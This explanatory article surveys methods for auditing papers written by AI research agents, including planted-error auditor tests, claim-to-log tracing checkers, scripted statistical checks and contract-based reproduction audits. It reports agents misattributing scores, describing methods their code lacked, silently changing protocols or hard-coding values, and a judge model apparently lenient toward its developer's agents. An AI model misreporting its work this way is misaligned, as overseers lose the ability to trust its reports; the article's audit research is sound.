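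After every query, the system saves a checkpoint containing the agents' conversations, the intermediate results, the report so far and the settings. It also saves a plain-text version for human readers. For each round, it records the hypothesis, the log, and the report before and after merging it into long-term memory. The code is under version control, and each saved version is labeled with its round and query. An auditor who doubts a number can find the query that produced it and open the code as it stood then.

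To test whether this helps, the researchers had three systems classify variable stars from their changing brightness. Two were Kosmos, a commercial AI scientist, and an ordinary coding agent that received repeated prompts to continue. Kosmos returned 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and other files. The coding agent left a single working directory of accumulated logs, code and figures.

The researchers extracted 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. They used eight kinds of alteration, including changed numbers, inflated effects, deleted caveats and descriptions of validation that never took place. Claude models made the alterations and GPT-5.6 models looked for them, so that an auditor wouldn't be checking the work of its own model family. The auditor used the same software and settings for all three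 systems. It labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

The strongest auditor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved an F1 of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's trace. Missing one of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flagging one sound claim would give about the same score. Scores were lower on the other two traces, and the gap was wider with weaker auditors.

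When the researchers gave the auditor only the reports, the F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Since half the claims were altered, an auditor could have scored 0.67 by flagging every claim. The low scores therefore mean that the auditor flagged few claims. If at least half of its flags on DiscoveryAgent's report were right, it caught fewer than one altered claim in five. Flagging few claims is reasonable without more evidence, because a well-chosen false number looks no different from a true one.

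### Scattered evidence

The errors the auditors missed suggest why the other traces were harder to use. In one altered claim, the Kosmos report gave the share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the true value was in a separate file that the data set's summary only pointed to. In another, the report put the rate of confusion between two rare types of star at 34% instead of 43%. Five of nine audits caught this error. The correct figure was in a notebook's output but not in the main results table.

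All three audits of one of the coding agent's claims missed that a warning had been deleted from its report. The agent had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate its model, and had disclosed this in its original report. The evidence was still in the directory but spread over separate experiments, so an auditor had to combine several files to notice the omission. In the same trace, two of nine audits missed inflated scores for rare types of star because several summaries mixed results from different model versions.

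These cases support Queen and colleagues' view that an auditable trace needs structure as well as completeness, but they don't prove that DiscoveryAgent's structure caused its higher score. The three systems wrote different reports about different experiments, so the altered claims differed too. The researchers had language models rate the difficulty of the alterations, and DiscoveryAgent kept its advantage among claims of similar difficulty. But mistakes already in a competitor's report could also have lowered its score, because an auditor that correctly flagged them would lose points for false alarms. A cleaner test would give the auditor the same run twice, once organised into checkpoints and once as unorganised files.

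The researchers were also evaluating their own system. They took sensible precautions, such as fixed random selection of the claims and automatic scoring against the known alterations. But they decided what counted as a claim and which systems to compare, so a replication by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

A more basic limit is that every altered claim contradicts something in the trace, since the unaltered version came from a report on that trace. The experiment therefore measures whether an auditor can detect that a report disagrees with its trace. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure scientific correctness. If DiscoveryAgent had trained on mislabelled stars and reported its results accurately, the right answer in this test would be "supported".

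Their genetics project contained an error of this type. In one round, the system needed to identify families of related genes, and it grouped genes whose names began with the same letters. It treated all genes starting with "CD" as related, although the shared prefix doesn't mean they are. This compromised the round's conclusion. A later audit found the rule, so access to the trace did help, but recognising the rule as a mistake took knowledge of biology. An F1 of 0.965 on altered claims doesn't measure how often an auditor would have that knowledge.

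### Measures of auditability

*From Fluent to Verifiable* proposes four measures of how auditable a system's output is before anyone looks for errors. They require the agent to have produced a provenance graph, a network that connects sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each connection has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and supporting connections also have a strength between 0 and 1.

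| Measure | Question | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Can a reader trace the claims? | Claims with a complete path back to their sources, divided by all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Do the cited sources support the claims? | Citations with *v*(*c*, *s*) > *τ*, divided by all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Does the report disclose conflicts? | Contradictions between sources that the system reports, divided by all contradictions between its sources |
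| Audit effort | How long does checking take? | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim, over a representative sample |

Here *v*(*c*, *s*) is the degree to which source *s* implies claim *c*, and *τ* is a threshold that depends on the field. In the paper's worked example, an agent writes a report that uses four sources to make three claims about a method for improving the accuracy of language models. One of the three claims has a complete path, so coverage is 0.33. One of the four citations supports its claim, so soundness is 0.25. The report mentions neither of the two contradictions between the sources and the claims, so transparency is 0. A second version of the report, with explicit reasoning steps, scores 1 on all three measures.

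This is an illustration, not a test of a working system, and the measures have gaps. Contradiction transparency requires a full list of the contradictions, which someone has to compile first. The definition of a source, a web address or publication identifier with an excerpt, is designed for literature. For the bicycle paper, the graph would instead have to point to a result file and the run that produced it. If the agent draws the graph itself, it can supply a plausible path for a conclusion it reached another way. Coverage would then be perfect, but the audit would start from a false account of how the agent reached its conclusion.

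*From Fluent to Verifiable* requires that verifying a claim take far less effort than generating it. It sets no numerical threshold, and whether an audit meets the condition depends on whose effort counts as generation. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the $15 cost of a paper from the first AI Scientist would pay for nine minutes of an expert's time, so almost any human audit would fail. An audit of several hours would pass easily if compared with the weeks a person might need to do the same research. *From Fluent to Verifiable* uses this human comparison when it discusses the training-efficiency case, in which evaluators spent hours working back through code and logs. The human comparison is more realistic for a single paper, but it doesn't help a journal much if agents can submit papers faster than its reviewers can check them.

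## Tracing each claim to its evidence

Claim tracing means following a statement in the paper back to the result behind it. An auditor can do this by hand for a few headline figures, but a paper may contain well over a hundred numbers. The pipeline's trace may contain many thousands, with the same value appearing several times. The auditor therefore needs a way to decide which result counts as evidence for each statement.

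### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a paper reports that a model has an accuracy of 0.87 on dataset B, but the logs contain 0.87 for dataset A and 0.81 for dataset B.

The auditor first extracts the claim and notes what the number measures and its value. Here the metric is accuracy, the dataset is B and the value is 0.87. A complete record would also include the model version, the test split and whether the figure is an average over several runs, because logs often hold separate results for each version, split and run.

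The auditor then looks for possible sources in the trace. A search for "0.87" returns only the result for dataset A, while a search for accuracy on dataset B returns 0.81. The auditor needs both searches because a search for the reported value won't find the number that the paper should have reported.

Next, the auditor decides which run the sentence describes. The dataset's name is enough in this example, but a real trace might contain five runs on dataset B with different settings. The auditor would then need the methods section to identify the run the paper reports. Finally, the auditor compares the values, allowing for rounding, and returns one of four verdicts.

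| Verdict | When it applies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The right run gives the reported value | The log for dataset B holds 0.868 |
| Partly supported | The evidence supports only a weaker claim | The paper calls 0.87 an average of three runs, but the log for dataset B holds one |
| Contradicted | The right run gives a different value | The log for dataset B holds 0.81 |
| Not verifiable | The auditor cannot identify the right run, or its record is missing | The log holds 0.87 but doesn't name the dataset |

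A search for the value passes the original claim, because 0.87 is in the logs. A provenance check returns "contradicted".

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, found a misreported score in a paper by the second version of The AI Scientist. The system had selected a solution that scored 22.79, but its paper reported 25.39, a score from one of the ablation runs. Four of the system's seven mismatched scores had this cause. One of the four was worse than the correct score, so these errors don't always make the result look better.

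Meng and colleagues also set out what evidence other kinds of claim need. A description of a method must match the code, and a citation must lead to a real publication that supports the point. A conclusion must follow from the claims it rests on. For example, if a baseline scores 0.84 on dataset B, the claim that the new model beats it holds if the new model scores 0.87 but not if it scores 0.81. An auditor who corrects a number therefore has to recheck every conclusion that uses it.

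Some false descriptions contain no numbers. Meng and colleagues built their own research system, ScientistOne, to keep its claims traceable. But one paper it produced described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with a search guided by a language model, while the submitted code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model.

### Misattributed numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wanted to know whether unsupported numbers in agent-written papers are invented or are real results in the wrong place. They used the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, in which 114 of 135 submissions failed on integrity, and began by reanalysing all 540 released judgments, four for each submission.

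When the researchers combined the four judgments, 469 of 2,376 integrity items failed. The failure rate was 52% for items that checked whether a paper's account of its method matched the code, 38% for items on tracing numbers, and about 1% for items on hard-coded values. In a typical case, a paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs recorded 320. Submissions from longer runs failed more items, but this pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for the agent and the task.

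They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files, and could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
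| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but came from the wrong source. The sample overrepresented claims that an automatic checker had already certified. After the researchers corrected for this, the share was 81%.

Some of these cases are clear reporting mistakes. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 (a measure of how closely a quantum state matches its target) for its proposed method, but that was the baseline's result. Another reported an error of 0.045 that was a standard deviation from a different run. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

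The last case suggests some caution about the four-in-five figure. When the researchers shifted the papers' numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, 88% of these false values still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore often match by chance, and annotators would label it "wrong source". The recurring patterns, such as a baseline's result reported for the new method, are stronger evidence of misattribution than the overall share. The six missing numbers weren't necessarily invented, since an agent may have computed a value without saving it or taken it from earlier literature.

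Two members of the research team did the labelling. They initially agreed on about 85% of the 48 numbers that both labelled. Agreement rose to 94% after the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules, in each case to the label the second had chosen.

### Context scores and decoys

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that traces numbers without using a language model. It extracts numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper's source and looks for matching values in the agent's machine-written result files. It ignores the agent's code and notes, because finding a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.

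For each matching value, the checker compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to the result. The context score is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|),

where *C* is the set of words around the claim and *E* is the set of words in the result's label and file path. The numerator counts the words they share, and |*C* ∪ *E*| counts all the different words in the two sets together. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The strict version of the checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

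The checker then repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are false values 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units above or below the reported value in its last decimal place. It certifies the claim only if the reported value has a higher context score than every decoy. This guards against false matches in files that contain so many similar results that almost any number would have a plausible match.

Suppose the claim's context in the example consists of "accuracy", "dataset" and "B". The result of 0.87 has the label "accuracy, dataset A", which shares two of the four different words, so its score is 2 / √(4 × 3) = 0.58. This is well above the threshold, but the checker doesn't certify the claim because one of the decoys, 0.81, matches the result for dataset B and scores 1.

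This outcome depends on luck. If the accuracy on dataset B had been 0.82, none of the decoys would have matched it, and the checker would have certified the wrong number. Real labels contain more words, but runs whose labels differ by only one word are still hard to separate with this method. The method also can't return "contradicted", because it examines only results that match the reported value or a decoy.

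One claim in the labelled sample gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the claim. Another claim gave an encoder's result as 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the claim. The annotators had labelled the first claim "traceable" and the second "wrong source".

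The researchers compared these rules on all 211 real claims, leaving out the settings and extraction errors. They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching results, and asked it to choose a label.

| Method | Traceable claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 100% | 94% |
| Context score without decoys | 60% | 15% |
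| Context score and decoys | 49% | 13% |
| AI verifier | 95% | 36% |

A search for the value catches few unsupported claims. It accepted 95% of those in the test half of the development sample and 87% of those in a separate set of submissions. The context score accounts for most of the separation between traceable and misattributed numbers. The decoys add little in this table, but they help the checker reject false values that sit near a plausible label. They reduced the share of deliberately altered values that the checker certified from 19% to about 1%.

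The full checker certified 85 claims, and 78 of them were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval: 84% to 97%). On the separate submissions, it was right about 27 of 29. However, it certified only 23% of real claims when the researchers weighted the sample to represent the papers as a whole.

The AI verifier settles far more claims than the checker but accepts nearly three times as many unsupported ones. How much this matters depends on the share of a paper's numbers that are unsupported. If half were unsupported and these rates held, about 73% of the verifier's acceptances would be correct, compared with 79% of the checker's. Using both methods gave the best results. Among claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

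### Claims that remain unverified

The checker did not verify 126 claims, but annotators had labelled 80 of them traceable. A reader who treated "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong about most of them.

The researchers examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right result, but the context score fell just below the threshold, often because the sentence reported several numbers. In six, a decoy matched equally well. In the other 18, a different result had the best score. None of these reasons suggests anything wrong with the claim itself.

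Reruns can also fail for reasons other than fabrication. Meng and colleagues reran the solutions behind 12 papers from a system called AutoResearchClaw and reproduced the reported score for only 5. Some of the programs crashed because helper files were missing from the rerun, and in other cases the system had used a modified version of the official scoring code. These failures show that the submitted files don't reproduce the score in the official set-up, but not that the agent made the score up.

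*Paper Pilot* (2026) proposes a writing system that keeps a person in charge but requires claims without traceable support to fail an approval gate. This is reasonable before publication, when the producer can still supply the missing evidence or remove the claim. But the gate needs to allow ways of establishing a source besides Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker, which on its own would have stopped about half of the traceable claims in their sample.

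### Recording the source with the number

Tracing numbers is much easier if the producer records where each one came from when writing it down. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, studied 26 values that people had typed into a materials laboratory's notebook without such a link, comparing them with the files attached to the same studies. Thirteen values matched what the notebook's software extracted from the files, four differed, and the software found no counterpart for the other nine.

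In one study, the notebook gave the hardness of a coating as 14.1 gigapascals, but the software read 8.97 from the stored file. The notebook didn't record which version of the software had produced the first value, and many files had no digital fingerprint to reveal later changes. Nobody could tell from the database whether the file or the software had changed, or whether someone had selected a different measurement.

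Penkov and Shen redesigned the notebook to store each extracted value with its source file, the software version and any selection a person made. For calculated values, it stores the formula. The notebook can then extract a value again and report whether it has changed. In two later studies recorded by agents, every stored value was still linked to its source and none had changed. This was a small test by the system's own developers, but the design addresses the fault they had found.

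ScientistOne links each sentence that contains a number to a line in the experiment log. A script checks whether the number is within 5% of the one on that line. Of 639 numbers in 15 papers, 627 passed. Most of the 12 failures were errors in the check, such as treating the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result, and at most four were real mismatches.

This 98% pass rate shows that the papers agree with the lines they point to, within a fairly wide tolerance, but not that those lines are the right ones. If the producer tagged the accuracy for dataset B with the log line for dataset A, the claim and the line would both contain 0.87 and the claim would pass. An auditor can at least open the tagged line and notice the mistake, which is much quicker than searching the whole trace.

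A claim ledger lists each claim in a finished paper with the location of its evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, includes a ledger that gives a file and position for every number. A script confirmed that the cited cells matched the stored results, but independent reviewers had not yet signed off on the entries when the paper appeared. Their review is still useful because a script can confirm that a cell contains 0.87 but not that it is the right cell for the sentence. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* proposes that the trace also record which step introduced each claim and which evaluation accepted or rejected it.

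### Disagreement between the checker and the judges

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their checker across the benchmark and obtained results for 99 submissions containing 14,577 numbers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents.

They attribute the gap to differences in how traceable the numbers are, because the checker found about half of the traceable claims in the labelled sample, both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents combined. Traceability can't be the whole explanation. If the checker found only half of the traceable numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, it could not certify 76% of all their numbers unless many of the certifications were wrong. The checker probably works better on some agents' files, perhaps because those files have clearer labels. The 76% figure also comes from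 only four submissions with 113 numbers.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the most puzzling case. In the submissions the checker processed, the benchmark's official judge passed 93% of the model's integrity items, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied an average of 2.4 traceability items per submission, so it may have checked a few correct headline figures and missed problems elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis because the uncertified claims they read included both traceable and untraceable numbers.

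The second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, used the same instructions and marking scheme as the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. It re-marked 30 submissions and passed 12 on integrity, compared with 6 for the official judge. It passed seven that the official judge had failed and failed one that the official judge had passed. Both judges usually gave the same answers when they marked a submission again, so random variation explains little of the difference.

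Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer. Its failure rate for their items was 8.6 percentage points lower than the official judge's, compared with 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's agents. But the official judge had failed only 3.5% of the OpenAI agents' items, so Claude's rate could not have been much lower, and the difference between developers could be due to chance. The judges also ran in different software. Nobody has established which judge was right on the items where they disagreed.

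### ARIS's three-stage audit

A traceable number can still be meaningless if the evaluation that produced it was unsound. Yang and colleagues therefore begin the ARIS audit with the evaluation code, before there is a manuscript to check.

In the first stage, a reviewing model, preferably from a different family than the producer, reads the evaluation code and its outputs. It looks for reference answers that came from a model instead of the dataset, and for scores that can be inflated because they depend on the model's own predictions. It also looks for claimed results that match no output file, metrics that the code defines but never computes, and conclusions that go beyond what the producer tested. If the accuracy of 0.87 came from comparing one model's answers with another's, this stage should catch the problem. The audit can't stop the project, but later stages receive its warnings.

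The second stage builds a claim ledger, which links each proposed claim to its evidence and marks the claim as supported, partly supported or invalidated. A claim whose evaluation failed the first stage can't count as fully supported until the producer fixes the problem. ARIS's list of components includes a separate reviewer for the first and third stages but not for this one, so the ledger may need checking.

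In the third stage, once there is a manuscript, a reviewer with no memory of earlier conversations compares the quantitative claims with the raw results and configuration files. It labels each claim, for example as an exact match, acceptable rounding, a number mismatch, a configuration mismatch or missing evidence. It also checks whether the paper reports only the best random seed and whether averages and improvements are calculated correctly. Because the reviewer starts fresh, it doesn't carry over earlier explanations or expectations, but it has to relearn the project.

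There is little evidence that tracing claims improves research. Yang and colleagues describe one overnight run of about eight hours, in which ARIS completed four rounds of review and revision, launched more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims. The internal reviewer's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10, but ARIS revises to raise that score, so the increase is not an independent measure of quality. Yang and colleagues don't report how many unsupported claims remained or whether ARIS removed any sound ones.

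Yang and colleagues say that they do not generalise from this run and have no controlled evaluation. They outline a future study that would compare different review arrangements on at least 12 paper drafts, with equal computing budgets. Three raters who didn't know which arrangement produced each review would help measure recall, false alarms and revision quality.

### Work for scripted checks

Some parts of an audit require no judgement, and ordinary code can do them reliably. Psychologists were running such checks on published papers well before AI agents began writing papers.

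The program statcheck tests whether the numbers reported for a statistical test are consistent with each other. Many psychology papers report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number related to the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. A program can recalculate the p-value from the other two numbers. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) applied statcheck to more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers with such tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an error that may have changed the statistical conclusion.

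Even this simple comparison has to allow for rounding. *Willingness to Share Research Data*, a study of reporting errors in psychology, gives the example of a *t* statistic of 2.3 with 15 degrees of freedom and a reported p-value of 0.034. Recalculating from 2.3 gives 0.036, so the reported value looks like an error. But the unrounded statistic could have been anything from 2.25 to 2.35, which means the correct p-value could lie anywhere between 0.033 and 0.040, a range that includes the reported value.

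Scripts also need results in a predictable format. In *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy*, the program statcheck could read results in 174 of 220 papers. The other 46 reported their results incompletely or didn't follow American Psychological Association style. A paper that the program can't read has not passed the check, so a summary should list it separately.

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05. An average of 3.45 is possible, but 3.47 is not. *The GRIM Test* applied this method to 260 recent psychology articles. Only 71 reported data that the test could assess, and 36 of those had at least one impossible average. The test detects fewer errors as samples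 grow, and with more than 100 people giving one rating each, every average with two decimal places is possible.

Both methods use only the paper, so they can't detect a misattributed number that is consistent with everything around it. For example, an accuracy of 0.87 is possible on dataset B. Scripts can check more when they have access to the trace. Dong and Chen use them to check file formats, units, whether calculations have converged (settled on a stable answer) and whether the record of sources is complete. The scripts run before any model reads the work, and a model can't overrule a failed check.

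Dong and Chen give an example of why arithmetic belongs in this layer. While preparing a new test, they required the auditor to convert units and state its tolerance before claiming that two numbers disagreed. On five pieces of work with no planted errors, the auditor quoted the correct conversion factor and used the correct inputs but got the multiplication wrong. Its error was as large as 0.0018 electronvolts (a unit of energy), about 20 times the 0.000088 electronvolt difference it was trying to judge. It reported contradictions in two of the five, the two in which its arithmetic was worst.

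A four-line script made the same comparison correctly every time, so Dong and Chen changed the rule to send such cases to a script. They tested one model on five cases and present the result as an illustration. Current models can often avoid the problem by writing and running a short program, if the audit permits code execution.

For the accuracy claim, a model could read the sentence and choose the log entry for dataset B. A script could then compare 0.87 with 0.81. But if the model chose the entry for dataset A, the script would confirm the wrong number. The audit report should name the log entry used for each verdict, so that a person can check the match without repeating the search.

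## Testing hidden constraints and unstated assumptions

Some hidden constraints don't appear when an auditor traces numbers to their sources. To find them, the auditor works backwards from the paper's conclusion, listing what must be true for it to hold. The auditor ranks these assumptions by how much depends on each, works out an observation that would refute each one, then runs the tests and reports what changed.

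### A worked example

In an invented example, a producer trains a model to predict from routine blood tests whether a patient has a kidney disease. One hospital supplied 12,000 records from 3,000 patients, four per patient, each labelled with the patient's diagnosis. The producer trains on a random 80% of the records and tests on the rest. The model scores 0.91, and the paper concludes that it can screen new patients.

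The score is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random record from a patient with the disease than to one from a patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

A scripted check confirms that the training and test sets share no records, and the log shows 0.91 for the correct run. The auditor then lists the other assumptions the conclusion depends on, most important first.

| Assumption | If it is false | Observation that would refute it |
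|---|---|---|
| The test patients are new to the model | The score is no guide to new patients | A lower score when each patient's records stay together |
| The blood tests predate treatment | The model may be detecting the treatment | A lower score without records from after treatment began |
| The recorded diagnoses are correct | The model may be predicting doctors' mistakes | Missed cases when doctors re-examine patients |
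| The model works elsewhere | The claim holds for one hospital only | A lower score on another hospital's records |
| The random seed matters little | The score is slightly too high or too low | Widely different scores from ten seeds |

The first assumption looks doubtful even before a rerun. A test record comes from a patient absent from the training set only if the patient's other three records also landed in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2³, or 0.8%. So more than 99% of test records come from patients who also have records in the training set. If a person's blood values are fairly stable, the model can match a test record to the same patient's training records and repeat the diagnosis given there.

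The auditor retrains the model with each patient's records kept together, and the score falls to 0.68. To make the comparison fair, the auditor uses the same amount of training data and a similar share of patients with the disease. Ten different groupings give scores between 0.66 and 0.70, so an unlucky split can't explain the drop.

The audit report should name the claim, the assumption and the test, give both scores, and state how much of the conclusion still holds. Here, the model scores 0.68 on new patients, and the 0.91 applies only to new records from patients already in its training data. The model still does better than guessing, so the finding weakens the claim but doesn't reverse it. Deciding whether 0.68 is good enough for screening requires medical judgment.

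### Tests beyond a new split

An auditor can choose from several other tests, depending on the assumption.

| Test | What the auditor does | Warning sign in the kidney example |
|---|---|---|
| Regrouped split | Keeps related records together, or holds out a whole site or period | 0.91 falls to 0.68 |
| Shuffled labels | Assigns the diagnoses at random and retrains | The score stays above 0.5 |
| Negative control | Looks for an effect that should not exist | The model can learn who was born on a weekend |
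| Alternative specifications | Changes choices that experts could reasonably make differently | The model beats simpler ones under only one rule for missing values |
| Extreme inputs | Enters blank, impossible or borderline values | A blank record receives a high risk |
| Independent reimplementation | Has someone rewrite the analysis from its description | The new code gives a different score on the same data |

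The details of a test can determine whether it finds a fault. If the auditor shuffles the diagnoses record by record, each patient's four records get unrelated labels. Recognising the patient no longer helps the model, so the score drops to 0.5 and the study passes despite its fault. If the auditor instead shuffles the diagnoses between patients, each patient's records still share a label. The model can learn that label from the training records and repeat it on the test records, so the score stays high and reveals the fault. But an auditor would choose this version only after suspecting that patient identity affects the score.

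### Where the assumptions come from

An AI critic can suggest assumptions that the researchers have overlooked. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs funding to health programmes, has tried this on its own research. One model summarises the recent academic literature on a programme, and a second reads the summary alongside GiveWell's internal analysis and looks for gaps.

The second model must generate 20 to 30 possible critiques, then select the best 15 for novelty and impact. It must also check whether the report already addresses each critique. The prompt sets categories, such as evidence quality and overlooked factors, and includes the question of why someone from the target community might say the programme won't work. GiveWell arrived at this design by trial and error and doesn't know which parts help.

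Across six areas of grantmaking, the method produced several critiques per programme that were worth investigating. One was that some children recover from severe malnutrition without treatment, which could make treatment programmes look more effective than they are. But about 85% of the critiques were based on misunderstandings of GiveWell's work or were unlikely to affect its conclusions, and the AI couldn't reliably filter them out. Researchers spent about 75 minutes per programme reviewing the output. If each review covered 15 critiques, they spent a little over half an hour per useful critique.

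The models also attached unfounded numbers to their objections, such as a 15–25% loss of cost-effectiveness. GiveWell thinks this was probably because they couldn't work properly with its linked spreadsheets. The critiques helped most where GiveWell had not yet covered the literature, as with syphilis, and added little on bed nets, which it had studied thoroughly. GiveWell later made a rough guess that about 30% of critiques might now be relevant, but it had not repeated the test systematically. These figures describe precision as judged by GiveWell's own staff, and nobody counted the weaknesses that the models missed.

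If the producer is supposed to follow a published method, the auditor can take the list from that publication. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes ABE-Ralph, a system that guides and audits agents as they reproduce machine-learning experiments. ABE-Ralph starts from a contract, a structured text file that lists the required code components, data and training, as well as the metrics and baselines for the comparison.

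The contract also limits how an agent may deal with a failure. If the graphics card runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64.

After the run, ABE-Ralph applies three checks, and the run must pass all of them. The numerical check requires

sign(*m* − *b*) = sign(*m*\* − *b*\*) and |*m* − *m*\*| / |*m*\*| ≤ *ε*,

where *m* is the new result for the method, *b* is the new result for the baseline, the asterisks mark the published values, and *ε* is a tolerance. In other words, the method must still beat the baseline if it did so in the paper, and its score must be close to the published one. The semantic check compares the code and logs with the contract to find shortcuts such as hard-coded values. The structural check parses the code to see whether the required components are there.

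Yu and colleagues tested the system on 30 reproductions from 12 areas of machine learning. Thirteen passed all three checks, and the other 17 had at least one violation.

| Violation | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | The agent tested one of three required configurations |
| Silent change of protocol | 6 | After a failed download, the agent trained from scratch instead of using the published weights |
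| Missing core method | 5 | The agent replaced a text generator with a lookup of exact matches |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | Simpler models beat the method in a scaled-down experiment |
| Correct values under the wrong names | 2 | Non-standard labels triggered false errors |

The 93% in the abstract is the share of runs that executed robustly, not a detection rate. That is about 28 runs, at least 15 of which had a violation. The trial used no planted errors and relied on ABE-Ralph's own checks to determine which runs counted as clean, so ABE-Ralph's recall and false alarm rate are unknown.

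The average quality score was 44.2 with all checks in place. When the researchers removed one check at a time, it fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check, 1.6 without the structural check and 5.5 without the semantic check. The score measures reproduction quality, so it is only indirect evidence about detection.

A contract based on a paper also inherits the paper's hidden constraints. If an agent reproduced the invented kidney study with the same random split and scored 0.91, it would pass the numerical check. An agent that kept each patient's data on the same side of the split would score 25% below the published value and probably fail.

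### Combining evidence from several tests

Testing a long list of assumptions raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a sound study, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) addresses this problem with a system called POPPER. To test a hypothesis such as "this gene regulates that protein", POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis that there is no such relationship. One agent derives an implication of the null hypothesis and designs a test of it. A relevance checker rejects tests that don't follow from the null hypothesis. Another agent analyses the data and returns a p-value, and POPPER then decides whether to continue testing.

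To combine the results, POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The conversion is

*e* = *κ* · *p*^(*κ* − 1), with *κ* between 0 and 1.

It then multiplies the e-values and rejects the null hypothesis once the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the accepted risk of a false positive. For a 10% risk, the threshold is 10. The product behaves like the money of a gambler who bets everything in each round of a game with no advantage to the player. The gambler's chance of ever multiplying their initial money by ten is at most one in ten, no matter when they decide to stop.

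Repeatedly testing data with ordinary p-values as they come in can raise the false positive rate. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports a simulation in which ordinary tests repeated over 100 interim looks at the data gave false positives in 37.6% of studies.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which POPPER tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The published figures correspond to *κ* = 0.5.

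| Round | Evidence tested | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical interaction with related proteins | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Effects of common genetic variants | No result | – | – |
| 4 | Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The three e-values multiply to about 61, so the published total of 30.78 implies that the failed third round also counted as a factor of 0.5. Both totals are above the threshold of 10.

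The guarantee holds only if each test follows from the null hypothesis, the agent chooses the test without having seen the data the test will use, and the decision to stop depends only on evidence already collected. POPPER's design agent therefore sees the names of tables and columns but not their contents.

To measure false positives, the researchers shuffled columns in the data to break any real relationship. The target false positive rate was 10%, and the measured rates on three sets of tasks were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%. POPPER confirmed between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Without the relevance checker, false positives rose to 13%, 34% and 30%. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate reached 78% on one set. The mathematics therefore gives little protection against false positives if the model designs irrelevant tests or analyses them badly.

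Nine computational biologists who attempted some of the same tasks had error rates similar to POPPER's, but POPPER worked almost ten times as fast. With so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a difference in error rates.

Shuffled columns are also an easier test than real data. Suppose ZAP70 doesn't regulate interleukin-2, but both are active in the same immune cells. Their activity would be correlated across tissues, and the second test would count that correlation as evidence of regulation. Shuffling removes such correlations, so false positive rates may be higher on real data than those measured.

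POPPER also addresses a different question from the one in the kidney example. A score of 0.68 would refute the null hypothesis that the model does no better than chance on new patients, so POPPER could confirm that the model works. To challenge the reported 0.91, the auditor needs to test instead the null hypothesis that regrouping the patients does not change the score.

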